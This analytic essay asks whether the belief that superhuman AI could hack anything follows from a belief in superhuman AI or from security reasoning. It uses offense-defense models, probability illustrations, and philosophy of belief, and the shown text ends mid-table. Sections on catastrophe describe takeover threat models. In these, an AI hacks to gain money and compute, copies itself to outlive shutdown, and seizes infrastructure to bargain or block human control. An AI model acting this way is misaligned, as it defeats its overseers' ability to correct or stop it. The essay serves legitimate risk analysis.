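# Does the belief that AI will defeat cyber defenses follow from a belief in superhuman AI?

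## The dispute over whether advanced AI could hack anything

People who fear that a future AI could escape human control commonly expect it to be a very good hacker. Many of them, the pessimists in this dispute, expect it to get into any computer system it needs. The optimists doubt that computer defenses would fail so completely, partly because defenders will have AI too. The two sides seldom discuss separately whether the pessimists' expectation is a judgment about computer security or simply follows from their belief that the AI will be better than people at nearly everything.

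### How break-ins work

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse a computer system. The flaw can be in a program's code, in how an administrator set it up, or in the habits of the people who use or manage it. The definition from NIST, the US standards institute, also includes weak security procedures and internal controls. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw, usually a piece of software. A patch is a fix that removes the flaw.

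Much depends on who learns of a software flaw first. If the developers do, they publish a patch and wait for users to install it. Publishing the patch also creates a risk, because an attacker can study it to identify the flaw and then attack machines that haven't been updated. If an attacker learns of the flaw first, no patch exists yet. Security experts call this a zero-day vulnerability because the developers have had zero days to fix it.

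One flaw often gives an attacker only limited access, such as an ordinary user's account on one machine, so attackers chain several together. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's announcement of a program to secure critical software, describes an example. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, and chained them so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. Some break-ins need no exploit, because an attacker can persuade an employee to reveal a password and then log in with it.

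Software has flaws mainly because there is so much of it. *Software Security* (2006), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), put Windows XP at forty million lines of code or more, not counting the programs that ran on it, and concluded that bugs are unavoidable in systems of that size. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had called complexity the worst enemy of security in *A Plea for Simplicity* (1999). Every new part can interact with the old ones, and testers can try only a small share of the combinations. Carelessness adds more flaws. In *A method to assess forgivable vs unforgivable vulnerabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) accepts that many flaws are complex and hard to avoid, and reserves "unforgivable" for those that are trivial to find and keep recurring.

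Even heavy testing can miss a flaw for decades. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation as one of the most secure in the world. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. According to Anthropic, the maintainers have since patched both. Both flaws were in large, widely used software, so they do not settle whether someone could build a small system with no flaws at all.

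### What "advanced" means

General capability is how well an AI performs across many different kinds of cognitive task. Today's leading models have a good deal of it, while a chess program has almost none, however well it plays. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. It calls the performance of such AI "jagged", meaning that a model can succeed at hard tasks and fail at some that look easier. More recent models are also uneven, even within one field. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results for that OpenAI model on separate sets of hacking challenges. The model averaged 100% success in simulated network attack but 52% in evasion, where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51%.

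Broadly superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An AI that hacked better than any human but was mediocre at everything else would not qualify.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and people disagree about whether it would be fast or slow. A lead is the time by which the most capable AI is ahead of the AI available to others. A six-month lead makes little difference to abilities if AI improves slowly, but could separate a human-level system from a superhuman one if AI improves very fast. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) discussed leads in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a thread answering the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's criticism of a takeover scenario. He thought a six-month lead was probably too big for the AIs defending against a hostile superintelligence to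 make up, and would have felt more hopeful with several companies within three months of the frontier.

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards against misuse disabled. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of model usage. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the newer model a head start. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets.

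OpenAI puts both models in its "Critical" category for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model in this category as one that can either find zero-day vulnerabilities in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

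### Why hacking matters in arguments about catastrophe

The catastrophe is usually a form of what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They say this would require an AI to have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment where it has, or can gain, the access to do harm. Hacking is a capability, but it also affects access, because an AI that can break into systems can reach places where nobody deployed it.

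An AI model is a very large file of numbers running on computers that their owner can switch off. Hacking is one way around this. A model that broke into bank accounts could use the money to rent machines or pay people. One that broke into a data center could use its computing power without paying. It could also copy itself onto machines without their owners' knowledge, and then shutting down the original would achieve little. Bengio and colleagues list this ability to replicate among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, and add that offensive skills could help an AI deter or block people who were trying to regain control. In February 2026, one obstacle they recorded was that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. A model that hacked into computers instead of renting them would not need to pass those checks.

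Hacking could also give an AI control of infrastructure. Anthropic notes that banking systems, medical records, logistics networks and power grids all depend on software, and that such software has always contained bugs. An AI able to stop a country's electricity or payments would have a threat to bargain with, even if it controlled nothing else.

The pessimists' case does not depend only on hacking, however. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses six "superpowers" that could help an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the chapter on these superpowers, lists hacking as one of them, useful for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure and for escaping human control. The other five are improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, technology research and economic productivity. An AI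 that could not hack might still earn money or persuade its keepers to let it out. Perfectly secure computers would therefore not end the argument about catastrophe, because other routes would remain.

### Two readings of the same belief

When a pessimist expects an advanced AI to hack anything, the confidence could come from either of two places.

The belief that AI will defeat cyber defenses could come from a judgment about computer security. On this first reading, pessimists think attackers have the advantage over defenders. They might give reasons familiar to security engineers, such as that an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to close all of them, or that owners are slow to install patches. Some pessimists do compare offense and defense. In the thread on Buterin's criticism, Kokotajlo remarked that offense generally beats defense "in the relevant sense, for AI-related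 stuff". This is weak evidence of a considered view on network security, because the remark was brief and the thread also covers engineered disease and persuasion.

A belief of that sort should respond to evidence about whether attackers or defenders are winning, and that evidence could favor either side. The skill that lets an attacker discover a flaw also lets a defender find and patch it first, which is why Bengio and colleagues considered it uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In a May 2026 update on its security program, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, and that the speed of progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. A pessimist of this kind has reason to worry less about hacking if maintainers catch up and break-ins become rarer while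 AI keeps improving, while an optimist who had trusted in defense has reason to worry more if the backlog grows.

On the second reading, pessimists assume an AI that outclasses humans at everything, and infer that it would outclass them at hacking too. They may not have studied how attackers and defenders compete, and their argument doesn't require it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), presents Bostrom's case this way. Its takeover step is a single premise, that an early superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on earth under its control. The premise includes nothing specific about network defense. Similarly, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled the chapter on a conflict with superintelligence *We'd Lose*, which gives the overall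 outcome without specifying a weapon.

The second reading also appears in the thread on Buterin's criticism. Buterin had examined the hostile AI's tools, including hacking, one at a time. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski replied that whatever method a misaligned superintelligence chose would probably be better than any specific plan people could name. A commenter, Gavin Runeblade, suspected that arguments over mechanisms are generally a proxy for the real disagreement, which is whether the AI will be that much smarter than humans. Runeblade's comment is an outsider's diagnosis, and a few people on one forum cannot speak for all pessimists. A person can also hold both views. Kokotajlo preferred offense to defense and also worried that the more powerful AI would think of a strategy the defending AIs had missed, which is a worry about a difference in ability.

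Developers also link hacking to general ability. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result of that broader capability", reasoning that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws. This is a company's explanation of one model, and it would take several more steps to show that general capability lets an AI hack any system.

What could change a pessimist's mind depends on which reading is right. Suppose defenders won every test like the one at the AI Security Institute for the next two years. On the first reading, pessimists would lose a main reason for their view, but on the second they could accept all the results and answer that none of the tested models was broadly superhuman. Likewise, optimists can accept that current models break into well-defended networks and remain optimists if they think that nobody will build broadly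 superhuman AI soon, or that takeoff will be slow and leads will be short.

On the second reading, settling today's cyber evidence would leave the disagreement about catastrophe nearly intact. It would have some effect, because a model's hacking results are also evidence of how capable it is in general and how quickly AI is improving. But Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to different views about future AI capabilities, how AI systems will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. A government may have excellent reasons to pay for patching hospital software, but on this reading it should not expect the spending to bring pessimists and optimists much closer together.

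## Four claims inside "AI can hack anything"

"AI can hack anything" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

- The existing-systems claim is that the systems in use now are weak enough for capable AI attackers to break most of them.
- The universal claim is that nobody can build a system that a sufficiently intelligent attacker could not break.
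- The gap claim is that an attacker far more capable than the defender will get in.
- The parity claim is that attackers usually beat defenders who have equal AI and equal resources.

Writing on AI risk often treats these claims as one. One paragraph of *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contains three of them. It begins with organizations that struggle with basic security, which supports the existing-systems claim. It then gives the old argument that attackers need a single weakness while defenders must build a perfect system, which supports the parity claim. It also describes attacks too fast for human defenders to respond to in time, which supports the gap claim because only the attacker has AI. The paragraph ends by treating all of this as a possible shift in the offense-defense balance. Testing each claim against a case chosen for it shows that the claims are separate.

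### An unpatched hospital network

Suppose a hospital never installed the patches its software vendors released years ago. An attacker doesn't have to discover a new flaw, because exploits for old ones are often public. A competent human could get in, so the existing-systems claim is true of this hospital whether or not anyone builds a superhuman AI.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls such places "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, employ too few security staff and patch late. It cites UK government figures showing that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Many weak organizations have so far avoided attack because skilled criminals were too few to attack them all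 and preferred targets that paid well. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove this protection by making each additional attack cheap.

None of this shows that attackers have an inherent advantage. In almost any conflict, an attacker who makes some effort will beat a defender who makes none, a result Murphy and Stone call trivial. They argue that research on the offense-defense balance doesn't account for these organizations because it assumes that defenders notice a risk and can invest against it in time.

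The existing-systems claim also depends on the date. It could be true in 2026 and false ten years later if hospitals came to rely on AI to install their patches. It also covers most systems, not all. Breaking into a hospital's network doesn't show that an AI could break into Google's, where engineers look for flaws in their own software and other companies'. How much the exceptions matter depends on what the attacker wants. An AI that needs computing power can pick the weakest machines on the internet, but one that needs the contents of a particular server has to get past that server's defenses.

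### A small program proved correct

A program of a few hundred lines can have a mathematical proof that it does exactly what its specification says. If the proof is sound and its assumptions about the hardware hold, the program has none of the flaws that the proof rules out, so no attacker can find one, however intelligent.

The universal claim implies that a sufficiently intelligent attacker would break a system built around this program anyway. To defend that claim, a pessimist has to argue that one of the assumptions will always be false, or that the attacker will bypass the program, for instance by deceiving the person who administers the machine. Either argument might succeed, but it needs reasons unrelated to hospitals.

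A single system that no attacker could break would refute the universal claim but not the other three. The hospital's systems would still be unpatched, and most companies would still run on millions of lines of ordinary code. An optimist who points to formally verified software is therefore rebutting only the universal claim, which many arguments for catastrophe don't need.

### A superhuman attacker against an unaided human team

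For the gap claim, suppose a broadly superhuman AI attacks a company with a good security team that has no AI of its own. The AI can read all the code it obtains, try many lines of attack at once, and write to employees more persuasively than any human con artist. The team can patch only the flaws that people know about, and the flaw in OpenBSD went unnoticed for 27 years.

Broad superiority supports the gap claim more directly than it supports the other three. Unless hacking is one of the few cognitive tasks at which people can still match the AI, the AI is better at it than anyone on the team. The gap claim adds that a large enough difference in skill decides the outcome, regardless of whether attackers or defenders have the easier job. Similarly, White wins more often than Black when chess players are equally skilled, but a grandmaster playing Black can still be expected to beat a beginner.

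The claim can still fail if the defender has left nothing to find, as with the small proved program. Even an attacker who gets in may not achieve what they wanted. In a 2017 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University discussed Stuxnet, a cyberattack by the United States and Israel on Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. By her analysis, it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. Sabotaging the centrifuges took detailed knowledge of how they worked. Engineers mostly pass such knowledge on in person, so the attackers needed expensive espionage as well as hackers. A superhuman AI might work out more from less information, but it could not read what nobody had written down.

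The gap also depends on who is defending. An AI far beyond any human has little advantage over a defender with an equally good AI. A pessimist who argues from "the AI is superhuman" to "the AI will get in" must also claim that the defenders lack a comparable AI or will not use it.

### The same model on both sides

The parity claim covers the case where attacker and defender have the same model and the same budget, so there is no gap between them. Of the four claims, only this one is about the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack.

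The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann) defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) extends the idea to other kinds of conflict, including cyberattacks. It defines two measures, using A for the attacker's investment, D for the defender's, and F(A, D) for the attacker's expected success. The ratio-for-success is D divided by the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success, so a larger number means an easier attack. The success-from-a-ratio is the attacker's expected success at a given ratio of the two investments. The parity claim is that this second measure is high when the ratio is one to one.

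The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the balance more loosely, as "the relative advantage between attackers and defenders", which hides the difference between the claims. Under that definition, a superhuman AI attacking a human team would count as an advantage for offense, even though the AI would win because of its ability and might win just as easily if it were defending.

Someone who rejects the parity claim can still hold the gap claim, which can be true even where the balance strongly favors defense. Suppose breaking into a certain kind of network takes ten times the resources needed to protect it. An attacker whose abilities are worth a thousand times the defender's resources still gets in. The parity claim would, however, be a good reason to believe the gap claim, because if attackers usually win on equal terms, they should win at least as often with a large advantage.

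Scholars disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage at parity. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments from the literature for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one. *Deception and Detection*, in *International Security*, argues that defense has more to gain from AI automation than offense does, because offense depends on creative deception.

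Slayton doubted that the general question has an answer. She argued that people can assess the balance between offense and defense only for specific operations between specific adversaries, because so much depends on the adversaries' skill. She attributed most of the offense's apparent advantage to its simpler goals and to poor management by defenders. If she is right, a long list of real break-ins is weak evidence about how attackers would fare against equally able defenders, because many of the break-ins will be cases of skilled attackers beating badly run organizations.

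### What happens when both sides grow stronger

Even if everyone agreed on the balance today, it might change as AI improves. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, when attackers and defenders both invest more, the attacker benefits while investment is low and the defender benefits once it is high enough. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

By analogy, an attacker can walk around a wall that covers only half a border. A wall twice as long covers the whole border and is much more than twice as useful.

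Their cyber model works the same way, with software flaws in place of stretches of border. A system has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The attacker wants zero-days, which in the model are flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. The expected number is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. With ten flaws, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days if each side puts in one unit of effort, 2.5 if each puts in five, 0.9 again at nine, and none at ten. Early on, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort on both sides gives the attacker more flaws that the defender hasn't seen. Later, the number falls because the defender has seen nearly all of them.

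The model makes three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, no new flaws appear during the contest, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe also give four more general conditions that are together enough to produce the pattern, though it could arise without them. In terms of software:

- A flaw that both sides have found is of no use to the attacker.
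- With enough investment, the defender can find every flaw.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have found a flaw that the defender missed.
- The attack as a whole gets somewhere if even one flaw works, and fails if none do.

Software differs from missile defense in the condition that the defender can eventually cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could launch enough interceptors at once to block every path, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. If they are right, the ship would take more hits as both sides added missiles, however far the build-up went.

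Mozilla, which makes Firefox, believes that software is different. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that its engineers used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which they fixed in a single release. It describes security up to now as "offensively-dominant", because there were too many places to defend with the tools available. But it adds that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Mozilla is claiming to be near the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. Finding 271 flaws does not show how many are left, so the claim is still a forecast. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier agreed that the technology favors defenders, assuming that they can patch and get the patches to users quickly.

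### An illustration with 20 flaws

A small calculation shows how parity and a gap differ. The numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real program.

A program has 20 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a. The defender finds and fixes each one first with probability d, independently of the attacker. Any given flaw is then usable with probability a(1 − d), and the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is:

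1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^20

| Attacker finds each flaw (a) | Defender fixes it first (d) | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.997 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 9.9 | practically 1 |

The two sides are equal in every row but the last. The attacker gains when both improve from 0.1 to 0.5, but the defender gains a great deal when both improve from 0.5 to 0.99. The attacker's chance is the same at 0.9 as at 0.1, although both sides are nine times as good. So a forecast that AI will make everyone much better at security work isn't enough to predict whether break-ins will become more or less common, because that depends on where the two sides start and how far they improve.

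Both probabilities may have to rise very high. Because one flaw is enough, the attacker's chance of success drops below one half only when both pass about 0.965. If both rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the average number of usable flaws would fall from 5 to 1.8, but the defender would still lose most of the time.

In the last row, the attacker is so much better than the defender that its success is not in doubt. The same would be true of a program with 10 flaws or 200, so a pessimist who expects a large gap can be confident about hacking without knowing where the world is on the curve.

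The gap has to be in the share of flaws found, though, and that share cannot go above 100%. Even an attacker who finds every flaw has only an 18% chance of succeeding if the defender fixes 99% of them first, and no chance if the defender fixes them all. Superior intelligence therefore decides the contest only if the defender has left a fair number of flaws unfixed.

### If both sides find the same flaws

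The calculation assumes the two searches are independent. Two copies of the same model, looking at the same code, might well find the same flaws. In the extreme case, the defender has already found and fixed every flaw the attacker finds, so when the two sides are at parity the attacker's chance is zero at every level of skill. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might make the two sides' discoveries more alike, and showed that this would favor the defender.

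The evidence on human researchers had pointed the other way. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's argument that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same vulnerability as a defender, so defenders' searches barely reduce the number of vulnerabilities attackers can use. The best study they knew of supported Rescorla but didn't settle the matter.

AI seems to be changing this. The software developer Willy Tarreau said that every day, two people were reporting the same bug to the Linux kernel's security list after finding it with different or slightly different tools, which had never happened before, in a comment quoted by Simon Willison's Weblog in April (2026). In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained that duplicate reports had made the list hard to manage, according to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow*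 (2026). The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any bug they find with AI as already public, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day".

This is good evidence that similar tools find similar flaws, but weaker evidence about attackers, since everyone in the sample chose to report what they found. An attacker with a private and much stronger model might find flaws that no public tool finds, and overlap would not help the defender much. Suppose the attacker finds 99% of the flaws, the defender fixes 50%, and the attacker also found every flaw the defender fixes. The attacker can use each flaw with probability 0.49, so across 20 flaws they are practically certain to have at least one they can use.

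Having the same model also doesn't guarantee that a equals d, because d includes fixing the flaws. Adam Shostack's *Vulnerability Finding*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, charts the results of Anthropic's program to secure critical software, from 23,019 finds to 88 published advisories, with a great deal of human review in between. If both sides find the same 18 of the 20 flaws, but the defender has patched only nine of them when the attack comes, the attacker has nine to choose from. Slow patching therefore has much the same effect as a gap between the two sides' models.

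### If new code keeps adding flaws

Real software also changes during the contest. Murphy and Stone point out that vendors alter their code, organizations add functions, and even a security fix can introduce a new vulnerability.

Suppose the program in the illustration gets an update every month, each with 20 new flaws, and each side has a 0.99 chance of finding any given flaw. The attacker's chance of getting a usable flaw is 0.18 in any one month and 0.91 over twelve months. A single lapse can also raise the attacker's chance. If one new flaw goes out before the defender has examined it, the chance for that month rises from 0.18 to 0.99.

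For this reason Garfinkel and Dafoe attached a condition to their long-run optimism. They argued that defense is decisively favored if tools let defenders find a large majority of their vulnerabilities, and find them faster than new ones appear. One clear advantage for defenders is that they see new code before anyone else. A company can have its best model search every update for vulnerabilities before attackers see the code, provided it is willing to delay the release until it has fixed what the model finds.

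AI also affects the bugs that defenders have to find, because it now writes much of the code. Mozilla's engineers warn that AI-written programs could become too complex for people to understand, and that the complexity of bugs could grow as fast as the ability to discover them, or faster. Defenders could then have better tools every year and still never find all the bugs. If AI instead writes code with fewer flaws than people do, defenders could finish sooner than better tools alone would allow.

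## What it means for one belief to be derived from another

The claim that pessimists derive their view of hacking from their view of AI in general can mean three things. The view of hacking might follow logically from the general view. It might be probable if the general view is true and much less probable if it is false. Or pessimists might have inferred it from the general view, whether or not the inference is good. A belief can be derived in one of these senses and not in the others.

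G stands for the belief that a broadly superhuman AI will arrive, and H for the belief that the leading AI could break into any system it needed to. H is weaker than the claim that the AI could break into every system, because H could be true even if some systems the AI had no need to enter were unbreakable.

### Logical derivation

One belief is logically derived from another if it cannot be false while the other is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives the example that anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is committed to believing that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. The article calls the second belief "merely derived", meaning that a person holds it only because of the first and would give it up if they gave up the first.

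The belief that AI will defeat cyber defenses does not follow logically from a belief in superhuman AI. Hacking could be one of the few cognitive tasks at which a broadly superhuman AI does not outperform the best humans. Even an AI that hacks better than any human could fail to break into some systems. A pessimist can complete the derivation by adding three premises: hacking is not an exception, the AI will be far more capable than whoever defends the systems it needs, and an attacker with such an advantage always gets in. An optimist can believe in superhuman AI and reject one of these premises.

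A pessimist could also define superintelligence as an AI that can, among other things, break into any computer. H would then follow immediately from G. But this definition would give optimists a new reason to doubt G, since they could expect AI to surpass people at nearly everything and still doubt that any AI could break into every computer.

Two people can hold the same beliefs but connect them differently, and the difference may not show until one of the beliefs changes. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel industry subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy, and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still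 expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

Two pessimists could differ in the same way if both became convinced that AI would never get far beyond human level. One who had judged computer security separately would still expect AI to break into everything, but one who had inferred this from a belief in superhuman AI would have lost the reason to expect it. Few pessimists would go as far as Bob and conclude that AI definitely won't defeat cyber defenses, because a less capable AI might still be an extraordinary hacker.

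### Probabilistic derivation

Since H doesn't follow strictly from G, probabilities describe the connection better. P(H|G) is the probability of H if G is true, and P(H|not-G) is its probability if G is false. H is probabilistically derived from G when P(H|G) is high and P(H|not-G) is much lower.

A high P(H|G) does not mean that a belief in H is derived from a belief in G. Someone who thinks network defenses are hopeless might put H at 0.95 if a broadly superhuman AI arrives and at 0.9 if it doesn't. This person may believe both G and H, but giving up G would hardly change their belief about hacking, because it comes from a judgment about computer security.

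### Biographical derivation

Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the connection between a belief and the reason a person actually holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, they most often analyze it as a kind of causation. They disagree about whether the reason must have produced the belief or must sustain it now. The difference matters for beliefs whose origins people have forgotten. Most people who believe that tigers are native to Asia, for example, cannot remember how they learned it.

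A pessimist might have inferred H from G after reading Bostrom, then found many other reasons for H during ten years of work in network security. To predict what would change this person's mind, we need to know what supports the belief now, which may have little to do with how it began. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes an account that considers only this current support. It holds that a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or abandon the belief on losing the reason. One test based on this account is to ask pessimists to suppose that AI will never be broadly superhuman, and see whether they still expect it to get past cyber defenses everywhere.

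The test can miss a reason when a belief has more than one. The article on the basing relation compares such a belief to a table with four corner legs and a fifth in the middle. Without the corner legs, the table would stand on the fifth, even though the corner legs had been enough to hold it up. Kokotajlo thinks that offense generally beats defense and also worries about a more capable AI outthinking the defenders, so he might keep the belief if he lost either reason.

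It is hard to tell from published arguments why someone holds a belief. *Why They Disagree* (2025) mapped the arguments that optimists and pessimists about AI made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found that they differed mainly in their causal models, forecasts, and ideas of intelligence and control, rather than in their moral values. But it warned that the reasoning people express "need not coincide with the private reasoning that produced an opinion". A pessimist may write about unpatched servers because readers expect a mechanism, but believe H for a much more general reason.

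### Derived beliefs can be true

A well-known 1971 example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer separates how a person reached a belief from how good the case for it is. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer trusts fortune-telling cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth, so he believes it. He then works through the evidence again and finds a complicated argument that does show the client is innocent of that murder. He sees that the argument is correct, but the murders were so horrible that he badly wants the killer to have been found, and only his faith in the cards overcomes that wish.

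The lawyer's belief that his client is innocent follows from the argument, but he holds it because of the cards. Philosophers disagree about whether he knows that his client is innocent. Alvin Goldman thought he doesn't if he believes it only because of the cards. The client is innocent either way, and as Bondy and Carter point out in *Well-Founded Belief*, holding a belief for bad reasons doesn't make it false.

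It may be reasonable to infer that AI will defeat cyber defenses from a belief in superhuman AI. A person who knows no meteorology can forecast a storm when the mercury falls in a barometer. The forecast is derived entirely from the barometer, but it is still a good one because falling air pressure tends to cause both the drop in mercury and the storm. Similarly, a pessimist who knows nothing about network security could be right to expect a superhuman AI to be good at defeating it. An optimist who shows that the pessimist derived one belief from the other knows where to look for a mistake, but hasn't shown that there is one.

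### Cruxes

A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. The term comes from double crux, a method for handling disagreements developed at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Suppose you believe A and your partner believes not-A. The two of you look for another statement, B, that you also disagree about. B must matter enough to both of you that you would give up A if you learned B was false, and your partner would accept A if they learned B was true.

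In CFAR's example, A is that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. After finding B, both people accept "if B, then A" and "if not-B, then not-A". They haven't settled whether schools should require uniforms, but they can now look for evidence about B.

Beliefs rarely rest on a single crux. CFAR allows that a person may have eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough. Duncan Sabien, in *Double Crux*, adds that someone whose crux has been refuted may discover that they had other, unstated reasons, and says that the method has not yet been formally studied. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related attempt, which brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI. According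 to *Why They Disagree*, such efforts took months and produced little convergence.

Forecasters give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, so they need a definition of "crux" that allows for degrees. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a language model to list four to eight sub-questions that a forecast depends on, and to pick those where reasonable forecasters would disagree and their disagreement would most shift the probability. By that standard, G is a crux for H if becoming certain that G is true or false would greatly change the probability a person gives to H.

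### Screening off

Sometimes, once we know one fact, learning a second no longer changes the probability of a third. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this screening off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers to his example of a traveling theater troupe whose two lead actors usually eat together at a restaurant. The food there is tainted one night in ten. Each actor falls seriously ill with probability 0.8 if the food is tainted and 0.1 if it isn't.

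With no other information, the chance that the leading man is ill is 0.17. Learning that the leading lady is ill raises that chance to 0.43, because her illness suggests that the food was tainted. But if we already know that the food was tainted, the chance is 0.8 whether or not we learn that she is ill, so the tainted food screens off her illness from his.

G might screen off present-day cyber evidence in the same way. If defenders started beating today's AI hackers, a pessimist who assumed G could dismiss the news as irrelevant to a far more capable AI. In symbols, P(H|G and the news) would equal P(H|G). The news could still matter to someone unsure of G if it made them expect slower AI progress in general.

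The screening may not be complete. According to the article on Reichenbach, a cause with many possible values may screen off its effects only when its exact value is known. G covers many possibilities, from an AI slightly better than the best humans to one far beyond them, and from a lead of days to one of years. Even if a full description of the future AI made today's results irrelevant, knowing only that it was broadly superhuman might not.

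Screening off also affects how much other people's opinions should count. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that a listener who fully understands a technical argument has little left to learn from the speaker's credentials. He allows that credentials are never entirely irrelevant, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. If a hundred pessimists all infer H from G, their agreement is good evidence that the inference is popular, but it doesn't amount to a hundred separate judgments about computer security. A reader who has examined the inference therefore gains little from counting the people who accept it.

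### A model with two variables

A small model shows what cyber evidence can do when people derive H from G. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody in the dispute has put them forward. The probability of H is an average over the cases where G is true and where it is false:

P(H) = P(G) × P(H|G) + P(not-G) × P(H|not-G)

Suppose pessimists and optimists agree that AI will defeat cyber defenses (H) with probability 0.95 if a broadly superhuman AI arrives (G) and 0.2 if it doesn't. They disagree only about the probability of G, which pessimists put at 0.8 and optimists at 0.1. The pessimists' probability for H is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80, and the optimists' is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.275.

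These two people agree about computer security, though they would seem to disagree seriously. G is a double crux for them. If the pessimist learned that no broadly superhuman AI was coming, their probability for H would drop to 0.2, and if the optimist learned that one was, theirs would rise to 0.95.

Evidence about hacking can change either conditional probability. The table shows what happens if both people accept the evidence and neither changes their mind about G.

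| What the evidence does | H if G | H if not-G | Pessimist's P(H) | Optimist's P(H) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
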